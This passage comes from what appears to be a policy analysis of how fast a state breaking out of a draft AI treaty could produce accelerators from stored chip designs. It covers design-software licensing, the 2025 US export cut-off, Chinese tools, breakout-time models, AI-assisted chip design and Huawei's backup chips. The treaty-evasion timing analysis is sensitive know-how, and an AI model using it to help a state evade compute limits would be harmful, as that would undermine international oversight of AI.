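| Test patterns | They remain valid if the logic has not changed | Adapt them to current test equipment |
| Firmware and compiler | They run the AI models of 2027 | Add support for newer models |
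| Engineering team | Half the original members remain | Train replacements from records and sample chips |

If the slowest path in 2027 took 0.50 nanoseconds, the chip ran at 2 gigahertz. With a recipe that makes this path 4 percent slower, it would take 0.52 nanoseconds and the chip would run at about 1.92 gigahertz, a loss the state would surely accept. If the new recipe instead makes a few paths too fast, engineers may be able to add delay with spare cells already on the die, which would require replacing only some of the metal-layer masks.

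Memory is the more serious problem. A state that had stockpiled old HBM stacks could use the processor almost unchanged. Otherwise, engineers would have to redraw the edge of the die and the wiring beneath it, and the state would probably have to pay for a new mask set. The revised chip would not be silicon-proven, so the state would again risk a respin.

The losses would be greater if the fab had retired the process in 2030. The masks would be useless and the layout would need replacing, along with the cells, SRAM blocks, timing results and test patterns derived from it. The logic code, the functional tests, much of the firmware and most of the compiler would still be usable.

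## Design software licences and licensed circuit blocks

A state whose fab had retired the old process could start again from its stored logic code, but only if it could still run the programs that turn code into a layout. Chip designers generally license these programs, mostly from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, on terms that limit who may use the software, where, and usually for how long.

### How a vendor grants and checks a licence

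Synopsys' *End-User Software License and Maintenance Agreement* (2014) describes one vendor's licensing system, although the company may have changed some terms since. The customer installs the program and receives a *licence key*. The key specifies the product and its version, the number of copies that may run at once, and the computer that controls access to the program, called the key server. The customer may use the software only at one site, meaning buildings within five miles of one another, unless it pays for wider use. The customer also needs written approval to move the key server elsewhere permanently.

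Synopsys may audit its customers, normally no more than once a year and with at least five days' notice. Its programs also contact the company's servers to fetch updates and detect unlicensed copies, which leaves records that might interest treaty inspectors. Siemens' *EDA Software Supplemental Terms* (2020) include a simpler licence that works on a single workstation. It may come with a *dongle*, a small hardware lock that the customer can carry to another workstation in the licensed area. Such a licence would suit a small team looking after an archive.

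Small customers often pay by the seat, which lets one engineer run one program at a time. Kundojjala and colleagues report that some larger customers buy a pool of tokens that any engineer can spend on any program, while the biggest 50 to 100 sign multi-year agreements covering much of a vendor's range. Synopsys also offers its tools as an online service with Microsoft. A state could not store a program that ran only on somebody else's computers, so its reserve would need software installed on the state's own machines.

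The most important difference for a reserve is between perpetual and time-based licences. Siemens says a perpetual licence "extends indefinitely" but includes no maintenance, while a subscription lasts for a fixed term and normally includes it. According to Kundojjala and colleagues, customers under the older perpetual model paid 15–20 percent a year for maintenance, and many stopped paying during downturns and kept using the version they had. A customer with a time-based licence loses access when it stops paying. Synopsys' agreement then requires the customer to stop using the software, return or destroy every copy, and certify in writing that it has done so.

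### Can a state hold perpetual licences?

A state may struggle to buy the software once and store it with the layouts, because the industry has moved to time-based licences. Kundojjala and colleagues date this move to roughly 2005–2015 and estimate that Synopsys and Cadence now earn 70–83 percent of their revenue from time-based or subscription arrangements.

Those percentages measure revenue, so they are only a rough guide to how many perpetual licences remain. Cadence classed 80 percent of its 2025 revenue as recurring, down from 84 percent in 2023, but that figure includes services, royalties and hardware leases. The other 20 percent, classed as up-front, comes mainly from hardware, individual IP licences and some software licences longer than a year. It is a poor measure of perpetual licences because it could include fixed-term ones.

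Synopsys' accounts have the same problem. Medici List, a site that summarises company filings, puts time-based products at 49 percent of the company's revenue in fiscal 2025, up-front products at 29 percent, and maintenance and services at 22 percent. The 70 percent at the bottom of the analysts' range therefore seems to include maintenance and services. In the nine months to July 2026, Synopsys (2026) reported $2.90 billion from time-based products and $1.95 billion from up-front products. Up-front products thus made up 40 percent of product revenue, up from 35 percent a year earlier.

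This increase is weak evidence of a return to perpetual licences, because Synopsys had bought the simulation company Ansys in July 2025 and emulation hardware, which also counts as up-front revenue, was selling well. Synopsys' *Form 10-K* (2025) says that it offers its simulation and analysis software under both subscription and perpetual licences. Engineers could use some of this software to study heat and mechanical stress in a chip package, but it would not give them all the tools needed to design an accelerator.

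Perpetual licences therefore still exist, but a state might not be able to get them for everything it needs. Vendors negotiate each deal individually, so a large buyer could ask for one, but the vendor would have good commercial reasons to refuse. Time-based licences gave vendors steadier income and stopped customers from skipping maintenance. Surviving licences from before 2015 would probably be for software too old to design a modern accelerator, unless the customer had kept paying for updates. In 2016, Synopsys was still counting early tape-outs at 10 and 7 nanometres.

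A government would also have trouble collecting licences from its companies. The 2014 agreement forbids customers to transfer their licences without Synopsys' written consent, and it counts the purchase of half a customer's shares or assets as a transfer. It bars them from using most of the software to design chips for third parties. A state laboratory that wanted to maintain a company's old accelerator would probably need its own licence.

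A government that had just broken a treaty might ignore a contract under Californian law, but it would still depend on the vendor for new keys, updates and technical help. TrendForce's *Synopsys Reportedly Resumes Limited Sales in China* (2025), citing the Chinese outlet Mydrivers, reports that Synopsys' contracts typically run for two to three and a half years, with a new key each year. If so, somebody would have to renew the reserve's software every year. The United States would be much better placed than most countries, because Synopsys and Cadence are American companies and Washington could probably require them to keep supplying it.

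### Fewer tools for a frozen layout

A finished layout already contains the results of synthesis, placement and routing, so a state that only wants to print it does not need most of the design software. The table separates the work of creating a layout from the work that remains after engineers freeze it. The product names come from Kundojjala and colleagues and from Synopsys' annual report.

| Task | Example product | Needed to create a layout? | Needed after the freeze? |
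|---|---|---|---|
| Simulating and emulating the logic | Synopsys VCS, Cadence Palladium | Yes | Only if the logic changes |
| Synthesis | Synopsys Design Compiler | Yes | No |
| Placement and routing | Cadence Innovus | Yes | For corrections |
| Timing signoff | Synopsys PrimeTime | Yes | After a correction or recipe change |
| Physical verification | Siemens Calibre | Yes | After a correction or rule change |
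| Test generation | Synopsys TestMAX | Yes | If the logic or test method changes |
| Mask data preparation | Synopsys CATS | No | Yes, unless the masks exist |

The greatest saving is in simulation and emulation, which don't need to be repeated if the logic stays the same. Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that a flagship AI chip needs 6–12 months of continuous emulation. Customers can buy emulators outright, but each system also costs $3–5 million a year in software and maintenance fees.

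*Mask data preparation* software turns a layout into instructions for the mask writer, the machine that draws the masks. It corrects the shapes for the lithography machine's optics and divides complicated outlines into simple ones that the mask writer can draw. A fab or mask maker normally does this work, so a state would need the licence there and might not need one at the design company.

Small corrections need more tools but few engineers. Suppose tests on the first chips show that one signal arrives late. An engineer reroutes a few wires on the upper metal layers, and a program recalculates the wires' stray resistance and capacitance. The engineer then repeats the physical verification and the timing checks on the affected paths. A few licence seats might be enough for this, although the programs would still have to handle a file describing billions of transistors.

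The archive should already contain test patterns, but its owners might forget to store diagnosis software. Such software uses test results to work out where on the die a fault probably lies, which helps a fab see why its yield is low. A state that stored only the tools for making masks might produce its first wafers quickly and then struggle to raise their yield.

An old version of a tool can be adequate for an old process, but it usually fails on a new one because it lacks functions as well as data. For example, routing software for 7 nanometres has to allow for *multi-patterning*, in which the fab splits one layer of the layout across several masks. At 2 nanometres, it may have to place power wiring on the back of the wafer. Giving an older router the new process's measurements would not enable it to do either job. Rule files cause a similar problem when they contain a type of check that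 the old program cannot perform.

The licence may also be an obstacle. Synopsys' key specifies a product version, and under the 2014 agreement Synopsys supports only the latest version and the one before it. A customer that lets its maintenance lapse can resume it only if Synopsys agrees, and must pay the missed fees plus a reinstatement fee. A state could therefore freeze its tools along with its layout if the fab kept the old process, but it would have to keep paying for updates if the fab changed it.

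Physical verification also depends largely on one program, Siemens' Calibre. More than 85 percent of the market uses it, and the major fabs require designs to pass its checks before tape-out. Siemens' terms allow customers to use rule files written in its proprietary language only with Siemens software. A fab that replaced Calibre would therefore need new rule files as well as a new program, and someone would have to show that both gave correct results.

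### Licensed circuit blocks

The software licence does not cover the IP blocks inside an accelerator. Vendors supply these circuits in different forms, which vary in how easily engineers can change them:

- **Editable source code** describes the block's logic. Engineers can read it, alter it if the licence allows, and synthesise it for another process.
- **Encrypted code** also describes logic, but only compatible design programs can read it. The customer can build the block into a chip without seeing how it works, so it would struggle to fix a fault without the vendor.
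- **Fixed layout**, or *hard IP*, is finished geometry for one process. It saves the most work as long as the state stays with that process, and it is of little use elsewhere.

Editable source code would be the most useful form for a state to store, but vendors guard it closely. Synopsys' agreement lets most outside contractors work with encrypted code at their own offices but see source code only on the customer's premises. It bars the fab and any contractors that compete with Synopsys from seeing source code at all.

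Customers usually pay for IP by the project. According to Synopsys' annual report, a typical licence covers a specific number of designs, with a fee for each design and sometimes a royalty on sales. A company that licensed a memory interface for one accelerator would need further rights to use it in the next. Arm lets customers evaluate its whole range for an annual fee and charges royalties only when production begins. Kundojjala and colleagues find that more than 70 percent of Arm's new agreements since 2019 take this approach. A state could study many of Arm's circuits cheaply this way, but permission to evaluate them does not cover manufacturing.

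Under the 2014 agreement, the licence for a block that carries a fee for each use ends when the customer stops selling the chip, and the customer must then return or destroy its copies of the block. A treaty that stopped sales of an accelerator could therefore end the licence too. The agreement exempts blocks already built into a chip, whose licence continues on its own terms. A company would thus have a better legal case for keeping an old accelerator's merged layout than for keeping a library of blocks for future accelerators.

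Hard IP is more restricted. The customer may use it only with the manufacturer and process named in the purchase order, and may not modify it without Synopsys' written consent. Using it at a different national fab would break the contract even if the geometry suited that fab.

Memory interfaces and high-speed links are especially hard to replace. An HBM interface has a digital *controller*, which schedules reads and writes, and a *PHY* (physical layer), which sends and receives the electrical signals. Engineers can move much of the controller to another manufacturing process as code. The PHY contains analogue circuits whose behaviour depends closely on the fab's transistors and wiring, so vendors usually supply it as a fixed layout.

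The links that join accelerators into a cluster have very tight timing. A "224G" link carries 224 billion bits per second over each connection, usually as two bits per pulse, so each pulse lasts about 9 picoseconds (trillionths of a second). A small change in the circuit's behaviour can smear one pulse into the next, so designers have to simulate the analogue circuits in detail and then measure manufactured chips. They generally need Cadence's Virtuoso, an analogue design program for which Kundojjala and colleagues see no credible competitor.

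Even the largest IP suppliers cannot offer every circuit for a new process immediately. Synopsys did not have the right blocks ready when customers began designing for Intel's 18A process, and it lost early orders to Cadence, according to Kundojjala and colleagues. A state with a less popular domestic process might wait much longer for a foreign supplier, if one would serve it at all. Its own engineers could design a slower interface, but the accelerator would then spend more time waiting for data. A stored layout with a working PHY avoids both the wait for a supplier and the slower interface, as long as the old process and memory remain available.

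### The US restriction of May–July 2025

In 2025, the United States showed how a government could cut a rival off from design software when it briefly restricted exports to China. In late May, the Bureau of Industry and Security sent letters to Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA requiring them to obtain a licence before exporting certain design software and technology to China. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025) says that such letters had traditionally named particular customers. These letters covered the whole country but bound only the companies that received them. The paper links the move to US–China negotiations over rare earth minerals.

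The vendors cut off access at different times. Caixin's *Major Chip Design Software Firms Block China Downloads* (2025) cites a source at a Chinese chip design company who said that Cadence's software and Siemens' Calibre were unavailable for download on 29 May, while Synopsys' software was still accessible. Synopsys suspended its services soon afterwards. By mid-June it had resumed some sales of IP and non-core hardware and partly reopened its support site, but sales of its main design tools were still on hold, TrendForce reported, citing Reuters.

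Kirkland & Ellis wrote that the letters left existing software installations in China unaffected but prohibited updates, patches and other services. According to the Mydrivers account cited by TrendForce, customers could also keep using IP they had already downloaded but could not download more. A team with a nearly finished layout could probably continue, but one waiting for a new interface block or a bug fix might have to stop.

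The restriction ended on 2 July. Synopsys (2025) announced that the Bureau had withdrawn its letter of 29 May with immediate effect and that the company was working to restore access. Cadence also began restoring access, according to Kharon (2025), a risk-intelligence firm.

Synopsys' letter and its withdrawal were 34 days apart. If customers' annual renewal dates were spread evenly over the year, about 9 percent of their keys would have come up for renewal in that time. The episode was too short to show whether installed tools keep running after a vendor cut-off. It is better evidence of how quickly updates and new purchases can stop. A cut-off in response to treaty breakout might last much longer, because the governments imposing it would want to prevent the state from finishing its chips.

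The rules changed again in September 2025, when the Bureau extended restrictions to firms more than half owned by companies on its Entity List, a US trade blacklist, according to a longform.social blog post on Cadence's annual report. In November it suspended the extension for one year. A Chinese company might reasonably respond to such frequent changes by keeping local copies and trying domestic software, whether or not its government wanted a design reserve.

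### Chinese design software in 2026

Several Chinese companies make software that could replace parts of the foreign toolset. Cadence's latest annual report names six Chinese competitors among its business risks, according to longform.social: Huada Empyrean, Xpeedic Technology, X-EPIC, Primarius Technologies, Univista and Giga Design Automation. The listing suggests that Cadence takes them seriously, but it does not show that their programs are as good as Cadence's or can handle a complete accelerator.

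The case for Chinese software is strongest on mature processes. Kundojjala and colleagues report that local firms gained market share there as export restrictions tightened. Synopsys' revenue from China, excluding Ansys, fell by 22 percent in fiscal 2025. Its managers said that customers they could no longer serve were looking for local alternatives, and the company has no obvious reason to exaggerate its rivals' success. But US rules prohibited some of the lost sales, so the fall does not show that customers preferred the Chinese programs.

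Chinese developers claim more advanced capabilities. Huawei and several domestic software firms developed tools in 2023 for chips at 14 nanometres and above, according to an AI-generated digest on Caixin's page. This claim does not show that the tools cover every task from synthesis to signoff, that independent customers have used them for a large chip, or that they work at 7 nanometres.

Independent evidence from 2025 was less encouraging for China. Kharon wrote in July that domestic alternatives such as Empyrean had not matched Synopsys and Cadence. In a June filing, GigaDevice, a leading Chinese chip designer, warned that reduced access to key software could harm its design work. Companies tend to list even unlikely risks in such filings, but GigaDevice evidently did not regard domestic tools as a complete replacement.

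Foreign vendors dominate the market for several important design tasks. According to Kundojjala and colleagues, Synopsys' PrimeTime has more than 90 percent of the market for timing signoff, and Cadence and Synopsys together have at least 90 percent of the emulation market. But these are global shares, which would hardly change if one national fab used a Chinese design tool for a few sensitive chips.

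These sources give only a partial picture of the position in 2026:

| Work | Evidence for Chinese tools | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Design on mature processes | Synopsys acknowledges that customers are turning to local suppliers | How many tasks the local tools cover |
| Design at 14 nanometres and above | Huawei and partners reportedly developed tools in 2023 | Whether outsiders have tested a complete set |
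| Design at 7 nanometres and below | No clear independent demonstration | Whether Chinese firms use such tools privately |
| Signoff and emulation for advanced chips | Foreign products dominate worldwide | How well domestic products work at a Chinese fab |

Licence terms make it harder to get better evidence. Synopsys' 2014 agreement forbids customers from disclosing benchmark results to third parties, so a company that tested Synopsys' software against a Chinese rival could not simply publish the comparison.

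Analysts also disagree about how hard it would be to catch up. Ethan Qi of the market research firm Counterpoint Research argued that design software has a lower technical threshold than other chipmaking tools, according to the digest on Caixin's page. Kundojjala and colleagues are more sceptical. They point to Mentor Graphics (later Siemens EDA), which tried to rewrite its whole software suite around 1990. The new version arrived years late, slow and full of bugs, and Mentor fell from first place in the industry to third.

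Mentor was trying to satisfy commercial customers with many different needs, whereas a state preparing for breakout might need software for only one process at one fab. The state's engineers could accept a larger or slower chip, and the fab could approve domestic checking programs that TSMC would reject. If China had stored a silicon-proven layout, it could focus first on mask preparation, physical verification and small corrections, and fully replace the foreign design tools later.

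## How much time stored designs save

A stored layout saves time only if a fab can print it before engineers could have drawn a new one. The simple model of breakout time assumed a suitable fab was ready on the day of withdrawal, so it gave the largest possible saving. The saving shrinks, sometimes to nothing, if the fab needs time to prepare.

### Design time and fab time

Let *F* be the time until a fab can run the process that the chip needs. Engineers can do the remaining design work (*D*) while the fab prepares, so the state has to wait for whichever takes longer. Masks (*M*) and wafer processing (*W*) follow as before, but it helps to separate packaging and test (*P*) from the ramp to the target quantity (*R*):

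breakout time = max(*D*, *F*) + *M* + *W* + *P* + *R*.

The formula assumes for now that the state can get enough memory. A reserve cuts the design time from *D* to a smaller value, *D*₀. The last four terms stay the same, so they cancel when we subtract one breakout time from the other:

saving = max(*D*, *F*) − max(*D*₀, *F*).

If the fab is ready before the stored design, the state saves the full *D* − *D*₀. If the fab is ready after the stored design but before a new one would be, the state saves *D* − *F*. If the fab takes longer than a new design, the stored design saves no time.

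Suppose engineers would need 18 months to produce a new design, but only one month to check a stored layout and release it to the fab. If the fab is ready in 3 months, the stored layout saves 18 − 3 = 15 months. If the fab needs 12 months, it saves 18 − 12 = 6 months. If the fab needs 48 months, it saves nothing, because even a new design would be finished 30 months before the fab was ready. The table repeats the calculation for shorter and longer design times, keeping *D*₀ at one month.

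| Time until the fab is ready | Saving if *D* = 12 | Saving if *D* = 18 | Saving if *D* = 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 9 months | 15 months | 21 months |
| 12 months | None | 6 months | 12 months |
| 48 months | None | None | None |

The three values of *F* are illustrative. Three months might suit a line that already runs the process and only has to clear other orders. Twelve months might suit a line the fab has converted to other work but could convert back. Forty-eight months would suit a new process, which seems realistic given that Intel took 40 months to get from version 0.3 of its 18A design kit to the first 18A product.

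One weakness of the formula is that engineers cannot finish a layout until the fab has settled its design rules, so with a new process, some design work would have to wait until late in the fab's preparations. A stored layout would not avoid this delay, though, because a layout drawn before the process existed would need the same work.

### Values for the other terms

Design time is the only value below with a good published range. Kundojjala and colleagues estimate 12–24 months from logic code to tape-out at 7, 5 and 3 nanometres, including 8–15 months for verification and 4–7 for implementation, which turns the code into a layout. In Tom's Hardware's *‘This is how AI should be used’*, Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, puts the industry's usual pace at 18 months to two years. The other values below are illustrative.

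| Term | Months | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| New design, *D* | 18 | Middle of the analysts' range |
| Stored design, *D*₀ | 1 | Illustrative |
| Masks, *M* | 2 | Illustrative |
| Wafer processing, *W* | 3 | Illustrative |
| Packaging and test, *P* | 1 | Illustrative |
| Ramp, *R* | 6 | Illustrative |

The last four terms add up to 12 months. A reserve would therefore cut breakout time from 30 months to 15 if a fab were ready in 3 months, and from 30 months to 24 if a fab were ready in 12 months. If a fab were ready in 48 months, breakout would take 60 months with or without the reserve.

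OpenAI's first accelerator, Jalapeño, offers a rough check on the manufacturing terms. OpenAI developed it with the chip company Broadcom, and TSMC makes it on a 3-nanometre process, according to TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño*. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) count about 16 months from the first hiring in mid-2024 to tape-out, which puts tape-out in about October or November 2025. Infobae's *OpenAI revela cómo diseñó el chip Jalapeño* (2026) reports that the first chips came back from the fab in May 2026. Masks, wafers and packaging would then have taken six or seven months, close to the six months in the table. These dates are approximate, and the actual time may be shorter, because Ho mentioned work that began in November 2025 and continued until tape-out.

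In June, OpenAI (2026) planned a ramp of about seven months for its Jalapeño chip, from the arrival of the first chips to the start of deployment by the end of the year. OpenAI could rely on TSMC's production lines and Broadcom's experience. A state under sanctions could easily take longer, though it might accept chips that a commercial customer would refuse.

A respin can add 6–12 months, and it would come after the fab was ready, so the delay could not overlap with the fab's preparations. Suppose the fab needs 12 months, a new design needs one nine-month respin, and the stored design needs none because the same line has already made it. The stored design would then save 15 months, instead of the 6 it would save if the new design needed no respin.

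### If the world dismantled its chip supply chain

Scher and colleagues suggest that rebuilding a dismantled supply chain would take a decade or more. This is a cautious judgement about a more drastic policy than their own, so it is not a prediction of how long breakout would take under their draft treaty.

If *F* were 120 months, engineers could complete six 18-month designs one after another before the fab was ready, so a stored layout would save no time. The state would gain more from keeping the fab's recipes and the people who knew how to run them, since those could shorten *F*.

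The draft treaty would leave the supply chain in place, so *F* could be short and a reserve could save a year or more. But a withdrawing state could also seize the chips it already had, so the 15 months saved in the example would shorten only the wait for extra capacity.

### The pre-treaty baseline

The 18-month baseline also assumes that the state has no existing accelerator it can make again. This could well be wrong for the countries most able to break out. If a domestic fab can still make a pre-treaty accelerator, the remaining design time is already about a month. In that case, a newer design developed in secret would not produce the first chip any sooner.

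In an intermediate case, a state might have a company with complete logic code for an accelerator but a layout that fits only a foreign fab. The company would have to redo implementation and physical verification for a domestic process. The analysts' breakdown puts those steps at about 5–8 months, although replacing the memory interface and other fixed circuit blocks could take longer. The table shows how much time a finished layout for the domestic fab would save each kind of state.

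| What the state already has | Remaining design time | Saving if *F* = 3 | Saving if *F* = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers and public material | At least 18 months | At least 15 months | At least 6 months |
| Logic code for a chip made abroad | About 5–8 months | About 2–5 months | None |
| Proven layout for a domestic fab | About 1 month | None | None |

The values in the first row are minimums because the analysts start counting from logic code, and a new team must first hire engineers and settle an architecture. Shan and colleagues count 16 months for Jalapeño, and subtracting the nine months between first code and tape-out leaves about seven months before the first code.

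A newer design could still help a state reach a large computing target sooner by giving more computing power per wafer, though it would not bring forward the date of the first chip. Suppose a state wants the equivalent of 100,000 old accelerators and can make 5,000 chips a month. It would need 20 months of production with the old design, but 10 with a chip twice as fast.

The ten-month gain depends on the new chip working. A state could not confirm that the design worked without manufacturing it, and inspectors would be watching the fabs. If the chip needed a nine-month respin, the gain would shrink to one month. The state would therefore do better to start making the old accelerator immediately and switch when the new one was ready. This makes a secret design more useful in the later stages of breakout than at the start.

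### How many chips a month?

The length of the ramp depends on how many chips the state can make each month. For a wafer of diameter *d* and a die of area *A*, engineers often estimate the number of whole dies as

π*d*² / 4*A* − π*d* / √(2*A*).

The first term is the wafer's area divided by the die's area. The second allows for incomplete dies around the edge. For a 300-millimetre wafer and an 800-square-millimetre die, about the size of a large accelerator, the result is 88 − 24 = 64 dies.

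Suppose, for illustration, that the fab has a supply of 1,000 wafers a month and that half of these dies are usable, including some that work after the manufacturer switches off a faulty section. Each wafer would give 32 usable dies, so the fab would make 32,000 a month. If the yield were only 20 percent, it would make 12,800.

| Target | Wafers needed at 50 percent yield | Time at 1,000 wafers a month |
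|---|---|---|
| 16 chips | 1 | Less than a day's supply |
| 1,600 chips | 50 | About a day and a half |
| 100,000 chips | 3,125 | About three months |

These times exclude the wait for the first wafers and the slow increase to full production, which is why the six-month ramp in the main example is longer than three months. For 1,600 chips, the ramp would be so short that a reserve could cut breakout from about 24 months to 9 if the fab were ready in 3 months. The saving would still be 15 months, but a larger share of the total.

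Memory or packaging could limit output well before wafers did. Each month, the state can complete only as many accelerators as its scarcest input allows. If in a month it had 32,000 dies, enough packaging capacity for 15,000 accelerators and enough HBM for 10,000, it would finish 10,000. Reaching 100,000 would then take 10 months at full output instead of about three. Jalapeño uses 232 gigabytes of memory, according to Infobae, so 32,000 chips like it would need about 7.4 million gigabytes.

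A late memory supply can also cancel most of the time that a reserve saves. On the illustrative values, with a fab ready in 3 months, the state would have dies after 8 months with a stored layout and after 23 months without one. If suitable HBM were unavailable until month 20, the state with a stored layout would have to wait 12 months to package its dies, and the reserve would save 3 months instead of 15.

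### AI-assisted chip design in 2025 and 2026

All these savings would shrink if AI greatly reduced the time needed to design new chips. Chip companies already use AI for some of the work. Cadence's Cerebrus, for example, tests many versions of a layout to find a smaller or faster one. Cadence says its customers had used Cerebrus for more than 1,000 tape-outs by early 2025, and Kundojjala and colleagues report that the chipmaker MediaTek used it to reduce the area of a die by 5 percent.

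Language models can do a wider range of tasks, including writing the logic code. The survey *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (December 2025) found no case in which language-model agents had taken an industrial-grade chip to tape-out without human help. Several projects in 2026 came closer, but they differed greatly in size and in how much of the work people did.

| Project | Task | Process | Human help | Silicon? |
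|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design Conductor | Simple processor core | 7-nanometre research kit | A 219-word specification | None reported |
| Design Conductor 2.0 | Inference block | FPGA | A short brief, then review | Only an FPGA layout |
| Redwood Nano | Small inference accelerator | FPGA | A specification by two architects | Only an existing FPGA |
| One-person project | Small verified system | Shared manufacturing run | One person directing agents | Taped out |
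| Jalapeño | Full-size inference accelerator | TSMC 3-nanometre | Under 100 people at OpenAI, plus Broadcom | Yes |

An FPGA (field-programmable gate array) is a chip whose logic the user can configure after buying it. It is useful for testing a design, but getting a design to run on one avoids most of the difficulties of making a new advanced chip. *Inference* means running a trained AI model.

Verkor, the company that developed Design Conductor, wrote both papers about it. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes how the system built a processor core in 12 hours. The system wrote a design proposal, reviewed it, and then wrote the logic code and a test for each part. It checked the whole processor by running the same programs on its design and on a trusted simulator and comparing the results. One comparison showed that the processor was executing instructions that a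 jump should have skipped. The system traced the fault and later rewrote parts of the design to make it faster.

The result ran at 1.48 gigahertz in simulation, below the 1.6 gigahertz its developers had requested. But the layout was only 70 micrometres on each side, so about 160,000 copies would fit on an 800-square-millimetre accelerator. Nobody could have sent the layout to production, because its design kit, ASAP7, is a research model of a 7-nanometre process that no fab runs.

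In *Design Conductor 2.0*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) gave the second version a harder task, which was to build a circuit that compresses the data a language model keeps in memory and performs part of the model's arithmetic. The work took 80 hours and produced a layout for an FPGA at 125 megahertz. They estimate that the circuit would cover 5.7 square millimetres on TSMC's 16-nanometre process. They instructed the system to ignore error handling, and a shortage of simulation servers limited tests of the full model to very short inputs. They found that human review was the main bottleneck, which is a problem for any breakout plan that relies on AI to replace a large engineering team.

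The Redwood Nano chip design, from the start-up Architect Labs, took less than two weeks. Peddie writes in *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon* that the company's AI system wrote the logic code, tests and supporting software, but calls the project a prototype and a projection. R&D World reports that two human architects wrote the specification and that the company is aiming at robots, drones and similar devices. Architect Labs expected AI-generated designs to reach tape-out on leading-edge processes later in 2026, but The Next Web's *Architect Labs raises $24M* notes that nobody had independently verified the company's claims.

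*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one person directing AI agents reached tape-out in five weeks, working evenings and weekends. The design went onto a community shuttle, a manufacturing run that many small projects share. This is good evidence that AI can reduce the labour needed for a small chip, but a large accelerator has far more parts that can interfere with one another, and its owner has much more money at stake.

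Jalapeño is the best evidence for large accelerators because TSMC made it and OpenAI has run AI models on it. OpenAI says the chip went from initial design to tape-out in nine months and that its models sped up parts of the work. Tom's Hardware counts the nine months from the first logic code. Nine months is half of the 18 months in the main example.

AI helped most with writing the code. The engineers used XLS, an open-source tool that lets them describe circuits in code closer to ordinary programming and converts it into Verilog. Xataka's *Diseñar un chip de IA suele llevar años* reports that AI contributed much less to the physical design, which still depended heavily on Broadcom and human engineers. Ho also said OpenAI was not claiming that anyone could build a leading accelerator with only Codex, its coding agent.

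It is hard to tell how much of the speed came from AI. Broadcom reuses much of its logic across customers' chips, which Tom's Hardware gives as another way to shorten a design cycle. But Ho said OpenAI had no existing code to refer to. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI's part was new and Broadcom supplied reused circuits around it. Jalapeño would then partly be evidence for the value of stored IP blocks.

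Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) points out that OpenAI did not design the chip for training new models, but a treaty might still cover a chip like this. Jalapeño performs up to 13,400 trillion 4-bit operations per second, so its score under the draft treaty would be 13,400 × 4 = 53,600, more than three times that of an H100.

### Does faster design make a reserve less valuable?

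A stored layout would save less time if engineers could design new chips faster. If a fab took 3 months to get ready, cutting the design time from 18 months to 9 would reduce the saving from 15 months to 6. If the fab took 12 months, the same cut would reduce the saving from 6 months to zero. If engineers could finish a design in under 3 months, a stored layout would save no time in either case.

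Design time may not fall that far soon. In the analysts' breakdown of an 18-month project, verification takes about 11.7 months, implementation 5.4 and physical verification 0.9. If AI halved the verification time and changed nothing else, the project would still take about 12 months. Even if verification took no time, more than 6 months would remain. AI would have to speed up physical design as well, and there are signs that it could. Infobae reports that forerunners of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI used late in the Jalapeño project, could work directly in Verilog and came close to operating some design tools by themselves.

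A treaty would not necessarily take these abilities away. The draft by Scher and colleagues would stop the development of more capable AI but preserve access to current applications, so a state could still use the design agents that existed when the treaty began if it had copies of the models, chips to run them on, and licences for the design software the agents need.

The strongest remaining advantage of a stored layout would be that somebody had already made the chip. If AI cuts the design time to 9 months but the new chip needs a 9-month respin, a silicon-proven layout would avoid the respin and, with a fab ready in 3 months, save another 6 months of waiting for the design. The total of 15 months is as much as it saved against an 18-month design that worked the first time. AI could reduce this advantage by finding more faults before tape-out, but the 2026 projects provide little evidence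 on whether it does. Jalapeño itself was revised, and its later B0 version delivers up to 25 percent more performance per watt than the first silicon, according to Tom's Hardware.

AI could also make an old reserve easier to use. OpenAI reports that when its engineers tested Jalapeño, its models raised the performance of the software for one common operation from 0.31 percent to 88.94 percent of the chip's theoretical limit in about 40 hours. Similar help could let a small team update the software for an accelerator whose original engineers had left. AI could help move designs between processes too. When Krishna and colleagues asked Design Conductor 2.0 for a 7-nanometre version of an encryption circuit it had designed for an FPGA, it restructured the circuit.

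If that ability extends to whole accelerators, states would have less reason to store a layout for every fab they might use. They might need to store only the logic code, a thorough set of tests, and proven layouts for the memory interfaces and high-speed links. And if the fab needed a year to prepare, even a design team that took nine months would finish before the fab was ready.

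## Huawei's reserve chip designs after 2019

Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, had the closest real equivalent to a design reserve. It spent years designing replacements for American chips. In 2019 it lost access to many of the originals, and in 2020 it lost access to the factory that made the replacements.

### The "spare tyres"

Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, traced Huawei's preparations to a failed sale of the company. In an interview published by Huawei (2019), he said he had agreed to sell it to an American firm for about $10 billion, but the buyer's new chairman rejected the deal. RUSI's *Huawei's 'Spare Tyre 2.0' and the Limits of US Sanctions* identifies the buyer as Motorola and dates the failure to 2003. Ren's younger executives opposed looking for another buyer, so he told them that Huawei would one day clash with the United States and should prepare. The company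 set up its chip design unit, HiSilicon, in 2004.

In mid-May 2019, the US government put Huawei on its Entity List, so American firms needed permission to supply it. On 17 May, He Tingbo, president of Huawei's chip unit, HiSilicon, told staff in a letter that the unit's backup products, or "spare tyres", were entering service. *Huawei's chip unit says it prepared years ago for doomsday scenario* (Li and Deng, 2019) reports that Huawei confirmed the letter was genuine. He Tingbo promised a continuous supply of "most" Huawei products.

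She gave no details of the backups, according to Sixth Tone's *Blocked From US Market, Huawei Chipmaker Pens Scathing Letter*, but other evidence shows roughly what HiSilicon had. Caixin's *Huawei Unit Says It Can Help Ensure Chip Supply Without U.S. Tech* (2019) mentions its Kirin phone processors and the Kunpeng 920, a server chip unveiled in January 2019. HiSilicon also launched several chips in 2019 to replace American ones in phones and 5G equipment, according to Caixin's *Huawei Has a Sanction-Proof Pile of Processors, but They Won't Last Long* (2020). The same article notes a gap in programmable chips for 5G equipment, which Huawei still bought mostly from US companies. Ren said that the most advanced products had the fullest backups, while some minor products had none and would be phased out.

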